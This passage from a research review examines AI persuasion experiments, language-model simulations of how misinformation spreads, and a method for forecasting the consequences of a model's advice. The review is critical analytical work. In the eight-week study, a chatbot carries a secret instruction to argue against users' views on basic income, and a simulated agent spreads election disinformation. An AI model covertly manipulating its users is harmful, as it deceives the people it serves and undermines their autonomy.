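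The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

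The 1.9 points that remained after ten months are useful evidence that the experiments measure real changes of opinion. A participant might report a new opinion just to please the researchers, but would be unlikely to keep that up for ten months. This argument doesn't cover the other 11 points, which didn't last, so some of them could have been politeness.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

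A message can change a voter's mind only if the voter receives it and then accepts it. Chen and colleagues took this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller and argued that research on AI had studied only acceptance. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on those who do. A survey experiment sets the share who receive it to 100%.

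To see how low that number can be, they advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their survey experiment, support among everyone who saw the advertisement would rise by 0.04 points.

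They also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, against $100 for ordinary video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to last outside the survey. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. With the experts' median answer of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbots. Their conclusion that chatbot persuasion is hard to scale up does not depend on this assumption.

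People may also dislike being approached. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. Participants rated openly persuasive contact as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than informational contact, and rated AI worse than human campaigners on five measures. These did not include willingness to take part, so the dislike may hurt a campaign's reputation more than its reach.

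Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cautioned that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, noted that chatbots moved voters several times as much as a typical advertisement does in experiments before the American, Canadian and Polish elections, but argued that there is still no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. On its own, this lack of evidence is only a weak reason to doubt that such persuasion is happening, because the reviews of the 2024 and 2026 elections could not have detected a moderate effect. A randomised experiment on people's ordinary use of chatbots can detect much smaller effects.

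### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone version, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks, everyone had the same ordinary assistant to get used to it. Their trust in it rose slightly.

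On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody with no conditions attached. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the assistant was to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view. It argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, at most once per conversation.
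- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary assistant.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The treatment lasted eight weeks, and participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. The researchers chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and automation. They tried to make the covert approach work, even testing the instruction on participants' real conversations from the first four weeks.

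At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The researchers expressed the results in standard deviations, a unit based on the typical spread of opinions in a group, so they could compare effects measured on different scales. They also treated the question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary referendum.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
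| Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect in the imaginary referendum (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A single open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and no sign that one was building up. According to Velez and colleagues, the effect of the hidden persuasion is about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate.

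The open conversation came at the end of the same study, with participants from the same pool and questions about the same issue. This rules out the explanation that Velez's participants were unusually stubborn.

### Why the stealth effect was so small

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, and by the end 60% of the group had seen a mention. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

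This lack of exposure explains only part of the difference between the two effects, according to a simple calculation that is not from Velez and colleagues. If the instruction had no effect on the 40% who never met the topic, its average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. If the 40% would have reacted in the same way, reaching everybody would have raised the overall average only to 0.06, about a sixth of the open conversation's 0.36. The open conversation's overall effect was about 10.6 times as large as the instruction's. Missing exposure accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and a weaker effect on the people reached accounts for a factor of about 6.

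The researchers also made a stricter estimate, because some mentions of basic income were so hedged that they hardly counted as arguments, especially when the assistant was supposed to oppose it. Only 44% of the stealth group had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The figure was 51% among people who answered the final survey, and the researchers used it to estimate an effect of 0.068. The conclusion is the same under either definition of exposure.

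The people who received the message probably accepted so little of it partly because a passing remark persuades less than a discussion. The sentences that named basic income typically came to 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one. In an earlier test in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with a model secretly instructed to present social media as beneficial. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with an instruction to be balanced, so a secret instruction can evidently work reasonably well when people are already discussing its subject.

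Timing is another likely reason for the gap between 0.034 and 0.36, and it makes the comparison less fair. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a stealth participant might have read the argument weeks before being measured. If the open effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 study, between 0.13 and 0.15 would remain after a month, only about twice the 0.068 estimated for people who received a covert argument. The social media effect also faded, from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and to an undetectable 0.03 after about nine.

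The main experiment provides some direct evidence of fading. Among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated stealth effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after correcting for exposure. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and people who talk about money on a given day may differ from those who don't. They had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how long each effect lasted, but unfortunately cancelled it because the initial stealth effect was so small. The open effect was large, and comparing it with the effect of eight weeks of use depends on knowing how long it lasts.

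Velez and colleagues also looked for a larger effect among people whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant more openings to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third did not change their minds more. This is weak evidence that more exposure doesn't increase persuasion, because if every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this test to detect reliably.

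### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested only basic income, an issue on which it should be easy to change minds, so the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised subject or in a prominent election. There would also be fewer opportunities to persuade people. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. The researchers also cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. However, a company could push a general political outlook across many subjects, and we can't tell from this experiment what many small nudges would add up to.

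Paying the participants probably increased persuasion by making them talk more. They had also consented to a study that might show them persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. The researchers invited nearly five million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who joined were more likely than registered voters in general to be Democrats and to vote.

Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but people keep using chatbots for much longer. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for three years may trust it far more than these participants trusted one they had used for a few months. The weekly results were flat, but most participants had so little exposure in the early weeks that they could hardly have shown a growing effect.

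The single chatbot also followed a deliberately mild instruction. A company could train a model to persuade, as in the 2025 study, or have it rely on biased sources, and either might work better than a few lines of secret instructions. But pushing harder could drive customers away. Even the mild instruction made participants slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. They did not use it noticeably less during the study, so it is uncertain how many customers a company would lose. An outside auditor might also notice that the answers had changed.

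Finally, the experiment randomised individuals, so it missed any effect that passes from one person to another. If a popular chatbot nudged all its users in the same direction, they would repeat its arguments to each other, which could multiply the effect, or expose the scheme and cause a backlash. To find out which, researchers would need to assign whole towns or social networks to different versions of a chatbot, and such an experiment would be much harder to arrange and to justify ethically.

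The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that secretly adding a mild instruction to a chatbot is a poor way to change opinions on a single issue within two months. It doesn't offer the same reassurance about chatbots that argue openly with people who want to discuss politics, and the survey experiments are more relevant to those conversations. People who want to discuss politics are a minority and often have firmer views than average, but some of them will be undecided voters asking for help. An AI company that sets a threshold for dangerous persuasive ability (a later section covers such thresholds) needs to know how often these conversations happen as well as how persuasive they are.

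### Could one point decide a vote?

An effect of 1 percentage point could change a close result. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum and the proposal would otherwise get 49.6%. If every voter used the same chatbot and it raised support by 1 point, the proposal would gain 100,000 votes and pass with 50.6%. If only a fifth of voters used it, the proposal would gain 20,000 votes and still fail with 49.8%. So a small effect matters most when one chatbot has a very large share of users and the vote is close.

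The experiment does not show that a company could achieve even this. Its assistant argued in both directions, depending on the user, and some of those shifts would cancel out in a real vote. A company seeking a particular result would argue in one direction only and would have to win over opponents, since persuading existing supporters further would gain it no votes.

The true effect may also be zero. The confidence interval for the imaginary referendum runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the data are consistent with a slight backlash, no effect, or a shift nearly four times as large as the estimate. The three-question scale gives slightly stronger evidence. Its result passed the test the researchers registered in advance, which looked only for movement in the intended direction, but its interval also just reaches zero. A similar experiment would need roughly 37,000 people to answer the final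 survey, more than 14 times as many as Velez and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point shift.

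## Simulated social networks as a test of how falsehoods spread

The eight-week persuasion experiment could not detect arguments passing from one person to another. To study that directly, researchers would have to release falsehoods into some real communities and not others, which would harm the people they were studying. They also can't rerun history to see how the same rumour would have spread if a platform had labelled it. Some researchers therefore use social simulations, in which a language model plays every member of a population. They release false stories into the simulated population and record what its members do with them.

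In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) argue that ethical limits on experiments currently favour propagandists, who can try any tactic on real people while people designing defences cannot. Older simulations gave each simulated user a simple rule, such as sharing a rumour once three friends have shared it. Users simulated by a language model can react to the wording of a post, so researchers can test a particular claim or warning label.

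### How a simulation works

Puelma Touzel and colleagues connected Concordia, a software library for simulating people with language models, to a working server of Mastodon, an open-source social network. They used this setup to simulate a mayoral election in a fictitious town. One candidate, Bill, promised tax breaks and jobs, while his opponent, Bradley, promised environmental regulation and social programmes.

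1. **Personas.** The program gives each agent, or simulated person, a name, a goal and a set of personality scores. A language model turns these into a life story.
2. **Memory.** The agent starts with memories from its life story and facts about the town, and adds what it sees. Before a decision, the program retrieves relevant memories and includes them in the request to the model.
3. **Network.** The program decides at random who follows whom, with more mutual follows than pure chance would produce.
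4. **Feed.** An agent that opens the Mastodon app reads recent posts. Each agent opens it about five times a day at random, with an extra 15% chance in every half hour.
5. **Decisions.** The model chooses what the agent does next, such as posting, liking or following somebody.
6. **Measurement.** Every half hour of simulated time, the program asks all the agents how they would vote and how much they like each candidate.

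The researchers simulated one day with groups of 20 and 100 agents, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play every agent. A run with 20 agents cost about $10. In the control version, voters first preferred Bradley to Bill, but Bradley's lead disappeared during the day. In the second version, the researchers told the voters that they cared only about having a stable job, and Bill led throughout. In the third, they changed only one agent, Glenn, who tried to win votes for Bill with disinformation. Bradley's lead had almost disappeared after five half-hour steps in the group of 20, but Glenn made little difference in the group of 100.

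Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that a larger population dilutes a manipulator's influence, so the number of manipulators would have to grow with the population. This is plausible, but Bradley also lost his lead in the control version, and each version seems to have been run only once at each size. In a town of 20, each voter accounts for about 5 percentage points, so two or three agents changing their minds for unrelated reasons could be mistaken for Glenn's influence. Repeated runs with five Glenns among 100 agents would be a better test. The researchers also suspect that Bradley's early lead came from the model's left-leaning tendencies.

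In *SandboxSocial*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues later based the personas on posts by real Reddit users and added real news. Even so, they advise against expecting the simulation to match the real world perfectly, and recommend using it to explore counterfactuals and find situations that deserve further study.

### Comparing fact-checking schemes

Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, used a simulated network to compare remedies. They started with 50 agents and added up to two more at each of 40 steps. About a tenth of the news posts were false stories from NewsGuard's catalogue, and the rest came from established news outlets. The researchers compared four conditions:

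- no fact-checking
- community notes, which agents write and rate themselves, as users do on X
- a third-party checker, played by a separate language model, which removes posts when it is at least 90% confident that they are false
- a hybrid of the last two.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three schemes suppress misinformation and increase engagement with true news, and that the third-party checker helps true news most. They base the second conclusion on the gap between engagement with true posts and engagement with false ones. But that gap can widen simply because agents become more active, even if false posts also get more attention. The table gives the total number of likes, shares and comments on false posts, with that total as a proportion of all engagement in brackets.

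| Model playing the agents | No fact-checking | Community notes | Third party | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

With the third-party checker, engagement with false posts rose roughly fivefold or more for every model, and the proportion of all engagement that went to false posts rose for two of the three. Community notes had the lowest proportion for every model, so the choice of measure changes which scheme looks best. The totals are also imperfect, because most of the engagement consists of comments, some of which may be corrections. Shares are less ambiguous. With GPT-4o, shares of false posts rose from 2 without fact-checking to 31 with the third-party checker, although shares of true posts also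 rose, from 84 to 752.

The Claude result is especially odd because the third-party checker correctly identified no false posts, yet total engagement was about 12 times as high as without fact-checking. Removing falsehoods can't explain the increase. The agents' instructions differed between conditions, which may have made them more active, or activity may vary a lot from run to run. Repeating each condition with a checker that does nothing would help separate these explanations.

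False news also spread no better than true news in any condition. This contradicts a well-known study of 126,000 stories on Twitter, in which Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news spread faster and farther. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. If so, they tested the remedies on simulated users who were already more careful than real ones.

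### How a story changes as agents retell it

Liu and colleagues counted reactions to fixed posts, but people also change a story when they retell it. Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, studied this with 10 real news articles and 21 personas played by GPT-4o. Each agent rewrote the article it received and passed its version to the next, for 30 rewrites in a row. After each rewrite, an automated auditor checked whether the text still gave the correct answers to 10 factual questions about the original.

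An article's misinformation index is the number of lost answers, from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the index over each chain and classified an average of up to 1 as "factual error", from 1 to 3 as "lie", and above 3 as "propaganda". When the same persona did all 30 rewrites, 66 of 210 chains (31%) reached the propaganda level. The young parent persona lost the most facts on average, while the medical expert and investigative journalist personas lost few. When the chains mixed personas at random, 179 of 210 (85.2%) reached the propaganda level.

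The labels are much too strong for what the index measures. A rewrite that leaves out four of the 10 facts and gets everything else right scores 4, which counts as propaganda even if every sentence is true. Many personas also had instructions to slant the story, such as the left-wing persona, which was to highlight economic inequality and corporate exploitation. Every agent also had to rewrite the text, whereas real users can repost an article unchanged.

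The difference between single-persona and mixed chains is more informative, because the auditor scored both the same way. One likely explanation is that a single persona keeps dropping the same sort of detail, so its losses level off, while each new persona in a mixed chain drops something different. If one persona drops facts 1 to 3 and another drops facts 4 to 6, a chain containing both loses six facts instead of three. The auditor would have to count missing and contradicted facts separately to show whether mixed chains also create more falsehoods.

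### Why small errors matter

A slightly wrong sharing rate can reverse a simulation's result. Suppose each share of a falsehood reaches 50 people and 1.5% of them share it again. Each share then produces an average of 50 × 0.015 = 0.75 new ones. Counting the first share, the expected total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4, so the falsehood dies out after four shares on average.

If each share of a falsehood reaches 50 people and 2.5% of them share it again, each share produces an average of 1.25 new ones and the falsehood can keep spreading. At that rate, a single share leads to an average of 87 new shares in the 20th round alone. Growth eventually stops because the falsehood runs out of new people to reach, but by then it may have reached most of the network. If only 1.5% share it again, each share produces an average of 0.75 new ones, and the falsehood dies out before many people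 see it.

Even at the higher rate, if people decide independently, the falsehood dies out by chance about 62% of the time because the first few shares don't prompt any more. A researcher who runs the simulation only once could easily conclude that a dangerous rumour is harmless.

Liu and colleagues' own comparison of agents with people suggests that errors of this size are realistic. They built agents from the survey answers of 204 participants and showed the people and the agents the same 30 posts. Posts received an average of 1.64 shares from people and 0.84 from agents, so the agents shared about half as often. The researchers still thought the agents' behaviour closely mirrored people's, partly because the differences in likes and comments were not statistically significant. If real people shared a falsehood 2.5% of the time, agents that undershared to the same degree would share it about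 1.3% of the time, and it would stop spreading after fewer than three shares on average.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show that how far a post spreads can depend sharply on the post itself. They studied AI agents in their own right, not as stand-ins for people, simulating 1,000 agents run on a small open model. In a sparse network, a post saying everybody should have the right to own a gun reached about 73% of agents when only 1.6% had shared it at the start. Three other political posts showed no such sudden jump. When one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared the gun post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

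Baumann and Starnini could also predict the results of whole simulations from the responses of single agents, as long as they measured how those responses changed with the number of accounts an agent followed. If individual sharing decisions largely determine how a post spreads, validation is easier, because researchers can compare those decisions with real people's and don't need a second society for comparison.

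### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, made that comparison with three surveys, which covered 486 Americans on public health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. They gave language models each respondent's demographic details, attitudes, habits and personal network (the people the respondent discussed things with). The models then rated how accurate the respondent would find false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing the respondent would be to share them.

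The simulated answers roughly matched the overall spread of human answers, and individual answers were moderately correlated with those of the real people. But believing a claim and being willing to share it were much more strongly linked in the simulated answers. The correlation between the two was 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate and 0.34 for politics among people, compared with 0.93, 0.96 and 0.75 in the simulations.

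Real people share claims even when they doubt them, because the claims are funny or because sharing them shows which side they are on. A simulation that leaves out these motives will probably overestimate how much fact-checks reduce sharing. Nearly all of its agents will stop sharing a claim once a label convinces them it is false, but some real people will keep sharing it.

The models' answers were also far too predictable. The survey profiles explained between 4% and 23% of the variation in human answers, but between 58% and 87% in simulated ones. The simulated answers depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and hardly at all on personal networks, even though those networks helped to predict the human answers in all three surveys. This limits the models' use for studying how falsehoods spread between friends.

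*Simulated Misinformation Susceptibility (SMISTS)* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, had more encouraging results. It used GPT-3.5 to write 160 life stories, 10 for each of 16 traits such as being elderly or distrusting scientists. GPT-4 then answered misinformation questionnaires as each character. Simulated older people and women were less likely to believe Covid-19 misinformation, as in an earlier human study, and the effects were similar in size. For claims that fact-checkers had only recently debunked, the characters' average scores were close to those of 200 human participants. The main difference was that more education was associated with greater belief in misinformation in the human sample, but had little or the opposite effect in the simulated one.

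These results conflict less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues mostly compared averages and the direction of effects across groups, and Choi and colleagues also found that the models did reasonably well on overall patterns. The serious errors appeared when Choi's team matched each simulated person with a real one and examined how the answers related to one another. Ma's comparison was also fairly lenient, because human studies disagree about several of these effects and a simulation's results can often match at least one study. Ma and colleagues say that their method can't fully replace human participants.

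Neither study tested how people change their minds, which a simulation has to get right at every step. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person. When the researchers gave the models the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant overall bias in either direction, but their individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

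When the models had to infer the starting opinions from demographics and personality, all six produced too many neutral views, and their later opinions were wrong too. Even with the correct starting opinions, they changed opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and they failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which a population that begins with real opinions can become less realistic as the simulation runs, because each round starts from the opinions that the previous round produced.

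The results also depend on which model simulates the people. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether repetition makes a claim seem truer to agents, as it does to people. They showed four small models a series of news feeds that repeated one statement, then asked the models to rate that statement and new ones. Only Google's Gemma showed the human pattern. Alibaba's Qwen rated repeated statements higher on everything, including how interesting they were, while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth ratings. Meta's Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower in other respects. A simulated campaign that repeats one lie could therefore succeed or fail depending on the model.

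Even the layout of a persona can change how simulated agents behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play a standard game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Rewriting a persona as a bullet list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but changed it by only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how they presented the agents' memories had little effect. Researchers therefore can't easily guess in advance which details will affect the results.

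Better models may fix some of these problems. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) trained 85 models of different sizes and found that larger ones did better on most simulation tasks but were no better at reproducing human biases such as risk aversion. Better information about the people being simulated may help more. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes agents built from interviews with over 1,000 real people, which predicted survey answers with 85% fidelity. This fits Pohl's finding that real opinions are more useful than demographics.

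Researchers have also begun to compare simulations with real online activity. *TeleTwin* (2026) models the messaging service Telegram using agents based on specific channels, and tests the result against real data kept out of the simulation. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) compares simulated sharing with three real cascades of hateful posts on the social network Bluesky. Its language-model agents were the only method tested that distinguished hateful from harmless content, though three cascades are too few to show how well this generalises. More such checks are still needed. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, found that the field had not dealt adequately with validation.

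### What a simulation can justify

Simulations are better at comparing remedies than at predicting how far a falsehood will spread, because some errors affect every remedy equally. For example, suppose real people share a falsehood 2.5% of the time, but simulated agents share everything half as often. The simulation would underestimate sharing, but it could still show that remedy A, which cuts sharing by 30%, works better than remedy B, which cuts it by 10%.

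| | New shares per share, real people | New shares per share, agents | Average total shares, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.25 | 0.625 | 2.7 |
| Remedy B | 1.125 | 0.563 | 2.3 |
| Remedy A | 0.875 | 0.438 | 1.8 |

The simulation correctly ranks remedy A above remedy B. But it also suggests that the falsehood would not have spread anyway and that the choice of remedy hardly matters. In reality, only A stops the falsehood from growing.

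Even a simulation's ranking of remedies can be wrong if the agents' errors favour one of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier simulation by Li and colleagues in which labelling posts with accuracy scores and blocking particular influencers both worked well. The result about influencers is probably more reliable, because when a few accounts have most of the followers, blocking them removes many routes for a falsehood, however realistic the agents are. The result about labels depends on how closely sharing follows belief, which the models in Choi's study got badly wrong.

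Simulations can also help researchers find mechanisms. Ye and colleagues simulated a network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation, running each setting 30 times. When they doubled the number of recommended posts from 5 to 10, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 54.2% to 56.8%. A platform could treat this as a reason to test feed length on real users. Ye and colleagues recommend stronger checks for causal claims than for exploratory work, and the strongest for policy advice.

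A forecast of how common misinformation will become is out of reach for now. Liu and colleagues decided that a tenth of their news posts would be false, so their simulation can't tell anyone what that share will be next year. A forecast would need real data on how many falsehoods people produce, who sees them and how often they share them, and small errors in the last figure could still ruin it. (Asking a model to foresee the consequences of a single piece of its own advice, covered in the next section, is a narrower task.)

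Researchers could test how much to trust these simulations by running them before field experiments and publishing the predictions. The eight-week persuasion study would have been a good candidate. Pohl's results give reason to doubt that a simulation would have predicted the study's near-zero effect. Agents that change their minds too readily, by small amounts, might well have drifted a little further every week.

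## Asking a model to foresee the consequences of its own advice

A language model can try to forecast what would happen if somebody followed one piece of its advice, rather than simulate a whole population. Developers usually train models on immediate reactions to their answers, which works for insults and obvious crimes but can miss harm that takes months to appear. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that forecasts the consequences of advice and uses the forecasts to improve it, much as a Go program searches through later moves before choosing one.

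### From an answer to a tree of events

An invented example illustrates the steps. An official in a town's water department tells a chatbot that residents are sharing a rumour about unsafe tap water. A first test was clean and a second is due on Friday. The official wants a short notice to calm residents. The chatbot writes that the water is "completely safe" and that residents should ignore the rumour.

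The request and the answer become the root of a tree. A second model, the projector, lists events that could follow from them, then events that could follow from each of those, one level at a time. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a time horizon, which can be immediate (days), short-term (months) or long-term (years). One branch might look like this.

| Event | Likelihood | Horizon | Severity |
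|---|---|---|---|
| News sites repeat that the water is completely safe | High | Immediate | Low |
| Families in older houses stop filtering their water | Medium | Immediate | Medium |
| The second test finds lead, and the town withdraws the notice | Medium | Immediate | High |
| Residents accuse the town of hiding the danger | High | Short-term | Medium |
| Fewer residents follow the town's next safety notice | Medium | Long-term | High |

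The search ends at a set depth, or when every event on a level is unlikely. The system then ranks the events by likelihood and severity, keeps the top ones, and asks a model which groups of people they would affect. In the example, these might be parents of babies and people with lead pipes. The projector then lists each group's likely concerns. A parent might complain of having mixed baby formula with unfiltered water because the town said it was safe.

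The original model receives these complaints with a summary of the most serious events and rewrites its answer. The new notice could include the date and result of the first test and the due date of the second, and advise people with lead pipes to keep using their filters until then.

This process takes a lot of computing. If every event leads to three more, a tree with five levels contains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 events for a single answer. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the results, starting from 12,000 prompts. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the preferred one, in this case the revised answer. The trained model answers without building a tree, which takes much less computing but leaves no forecast to inspect.

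### What the scores measure

To test whether models notice indirect harm, Sun and colleagues made a set of 100 prompts about matters such as education, work and relationships. The prompts contain no openly harmful request, but acting on the answers could hurt somebody. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, a language model drafted possible long-term consequences for each one, and human annotators checked the drafts and decided on the final labels. The new method improved accuracy on this set by more than 20% compared with three other techniques:

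- chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering
- best-of-N, in which it writes several answers and keeps the best
- debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers.

The annotators read a model's draft consequences before they labelled the prompts. This gives an advantage to any method that also drafts consequences with a model, and the method's score does not drop when it misses harms that neither the model nor the annotators thought of. The set also focuses on prompts that could cause harm, so it is a weak test of how often a method raises false alarms.

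The team then compared whole answers on three existing safety benchmarks, using 100 prompts from each. GPT-4o read two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table shows how often the new method won and lost.

| Model writing the answers | Compared with | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Chain-of-thought | 95% to 1% | 83% to 9% | 61% to 28% |
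| Vicuna | Best-of-N | 95% to 2% | 77% to 13% | 52% to 31% |
| Vicuna | Debate | 92% to 2% | 76% to 14% | 54% to 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chain-of-thought | 99% to 1% | 71% to 23% | 55% to 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best-of-N | 99% to 0% | 62% to 18% | 52% to 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Debate | 99% to 0% | 61% to 18% | 50% to 39% |

The largest improvements came on AdvBench, where foresight matters least because the instructions are openly harmful and the problem is clear without a five-step forecast. The Vicuna model was also an "uncensored" version, made without the usual training to refuse, so almost any reminder to be careful might have improved its answers. The three techniques did not include a plain instruction to consider safety, which would have been a useful comparison.

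The method did worst on WildGuardMix, where some prompts hide a harmful request in a long story, which the projector handles poorly. With GPT-4o-mini, the 50 to 39 result against debate is weak evidence of an advantage, because two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

Training preserved only part of the gain. On AdvBench, the trained model won 33% of comparisons with a model trained on debate and tied 61%. A good forecast also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one case, a user asked how long a getaway driver should wait during a shop robbery. The projector described the consequences sensibly, and the revised answer urged the user to reconsider, but it then recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

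### Whether the predicted events were right

GPT-4o judged the answers without checking whether the predicted events would happen. It might rate an answer highly for describing a lawsuit and a public outcry even if neither was likely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that model judges can be swayed by style and may favour text from related models. The second bias could apply here because the answers were built on forecasts by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller related model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context departed from their prior views. A correct but surprising forecast might therefore do little to improve GPT-4o's verdict on an answer.

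People have a similar problem with explanations. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can sound detailed and persuasive without being accurate. Its measure, which combined 60 scores for the reasoning behind each forecast, had a correlation of only 0.19 with accuracy, though older methods did much worse.

Sun and colleagues compared one forecast with history. They wrote a prompt in the voice of a car company's head of engineering, who wanted software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it. Volkswagen did this in the Dieselgate scandal. The prompt left out the year and all names. The model first explained how to design the software. The projector then predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised strongly against the plan.

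This is weak evidence of foresight, because the scandal was widely reported years before these models were trained. Leaving out the names probably didn't hide it, since software that recognises an emissions test is its most distinctive feature. Telling models to ignore what they know also works only partly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer questions about past events using only information from before 2023. Models normally do better on such questions than on ones whose answers they could not know. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage, and only 33% for questions about politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning usually showed no sign of later information, even when their forecasts still benefited from it.

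A model trained on no text about Volkswagen could still predict that cheating a regulator might lead to an investigation. A harder test would use many decisions made after the model's training, including some that looked risky but turned out fine.

Sun and colleagues also checked the projected chains for errors. Of those they found, 71.6% were causal, 16.2% logical, 5.4% about timing, 1.4% factual and 5.4% of other kinds. The third event in the water example has a causal error. The town might well withdraw its notice after a bad test, but not because families had stopped using filters.

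The 71.6% is the share of errors that were causal, not an error rate. The percentages would fit a total of 74 errors, 53 of them causal. That would make the projector nearly useless at causation if it had predicted 100 events, but very good if it had predicted 5,000. The inspectors were also looking for inconsistencies, so they might have passed a coherent chain of events that would never happen.

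### The arithmetic of long chains

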